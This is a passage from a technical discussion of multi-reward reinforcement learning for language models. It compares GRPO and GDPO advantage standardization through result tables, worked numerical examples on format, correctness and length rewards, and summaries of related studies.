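| Untrained | 37.9% | 0.1% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 50.6% | 2.0% | 37.9% | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 47.2% | 1.5% | 39.1% | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 55.4% | 2.5% | 40.6% | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's lead over GRPO was smaller, at 40.9% against 39.2% in accuracy and 82.2% against 81.6% in format.

An average of 0% over five runs means that no run learned the format, so chance is not the reason. Liu and colleagues conclude that removing the division can make training unstable. A more specific explanation is that the two rewards have different scales. In a group of four where only the format differs and one response gets it right, that response's advantage is 0.75 without the division. If instead one response has perfect tool calls and the other three score −3, the best response's advantage is 4.5. The division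 makes both advantages 1.73. Without it, groups that could help the model learn the format contribute very little, and the model mostly learns correctness. The training curves fit this explanation, since the undivided version's correctness reward matched GDPO's and exceeded GRPO's.

But slow learning alone would have left the format rate near its starting value of 4.7%, so something must also have pushed it down. Perhaps dropping the required structure made correct calls easier to produce. A run without the division but with the format reward multiplied by 6 would show whether scale was the problem. GDPO's lead over GRPO also isn't purely due to separate standardization, because only GDPO had the extra batch step. GDPO occasionally failed to converge without that step.

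*Two is better than one* (2026) compares standardizing each reward separately with adding the rewards before standardizing, while keeping the overall size of the advantages about equal. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on rewards that need no answer key, including the model's own certainty. Accuracy held its peak through training with separate standardization, but it peaked early and drifted down when the rewards were added first.

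### When equal influence is a mistake

Standardizing each reward separately gives them all a similar influence, which is harmful if one matters much more than the others. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, and only one response, a correct one, has the wrong format. Adding the 0/1 rewards before standardizing gives that response the same advantage as each wrong one, −0.77. Under GDPO, before the batch step, it gets $1 - 2.65 = -1.65$ and each wrong response gets −0.62, so the update discourages the badly formatted correct response far more strongly than any wrong one.

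The constant $\varepsilon$ doesn't prevent this. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which uses GDPO, relies on $\varepsilon$ to stabilize rewards that are nearly constant within a group. But at its usual size, $\varepsilon$ helps only when a reward is constant or very nearly constant. A single format failure among eight responses still gets a normalized advantage of −2.65.

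*What Broke & Why* reports four failed attempts at this kind of training. The plain version, with five rewards, failed because the other four diluted the correctness signal. When five rewards are uncorrelated, correctness accounts for a fifth of the variance of the advantages. Two of the other runs learned nothing, and one was unstable. These are brief entries from one team's logs, and one run also ran out of memory, so they suggest that this training can fail but tell us little about how often. The guide advises keeping correctness as the dominant reward and granting the others only to correct responses.

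That advice works in the example above. If only correct responses can earn the format reward, GDPO gives an advantage of 2.29 to the three responses that earn both rewards, 0.23 to the correct but badly formatted one, and −1.77 to each wrong one.

Liu and colleagues tested the same idea on mathematics, with a second reward for staying under 4,000 tokens. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the results on AIME were:

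| Length reward | GRPO: accuracy, over the limit | GDPO: accuracy, over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| For any short response | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Only for short correct responses | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |

Before training, the model scored 55.4% and exceeded the limit 85.6% of the time. Only GDPO with the conditional reward improved on that accuracy.

Lowering the weight of the unconditional length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often responses were too long. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn. For GRPO, the invariance to $a(x)$ may be part of the reason. If all sixteen responses in a group are correct and one is too long, the long response has an advantage of −3.87 whatever the weight, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the weight. This cancellation matters only if their program kept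 such groups in the batch, and it can't explain why lowering the weight had almost as little effect under GDPO, which applies the weights after standardizing.
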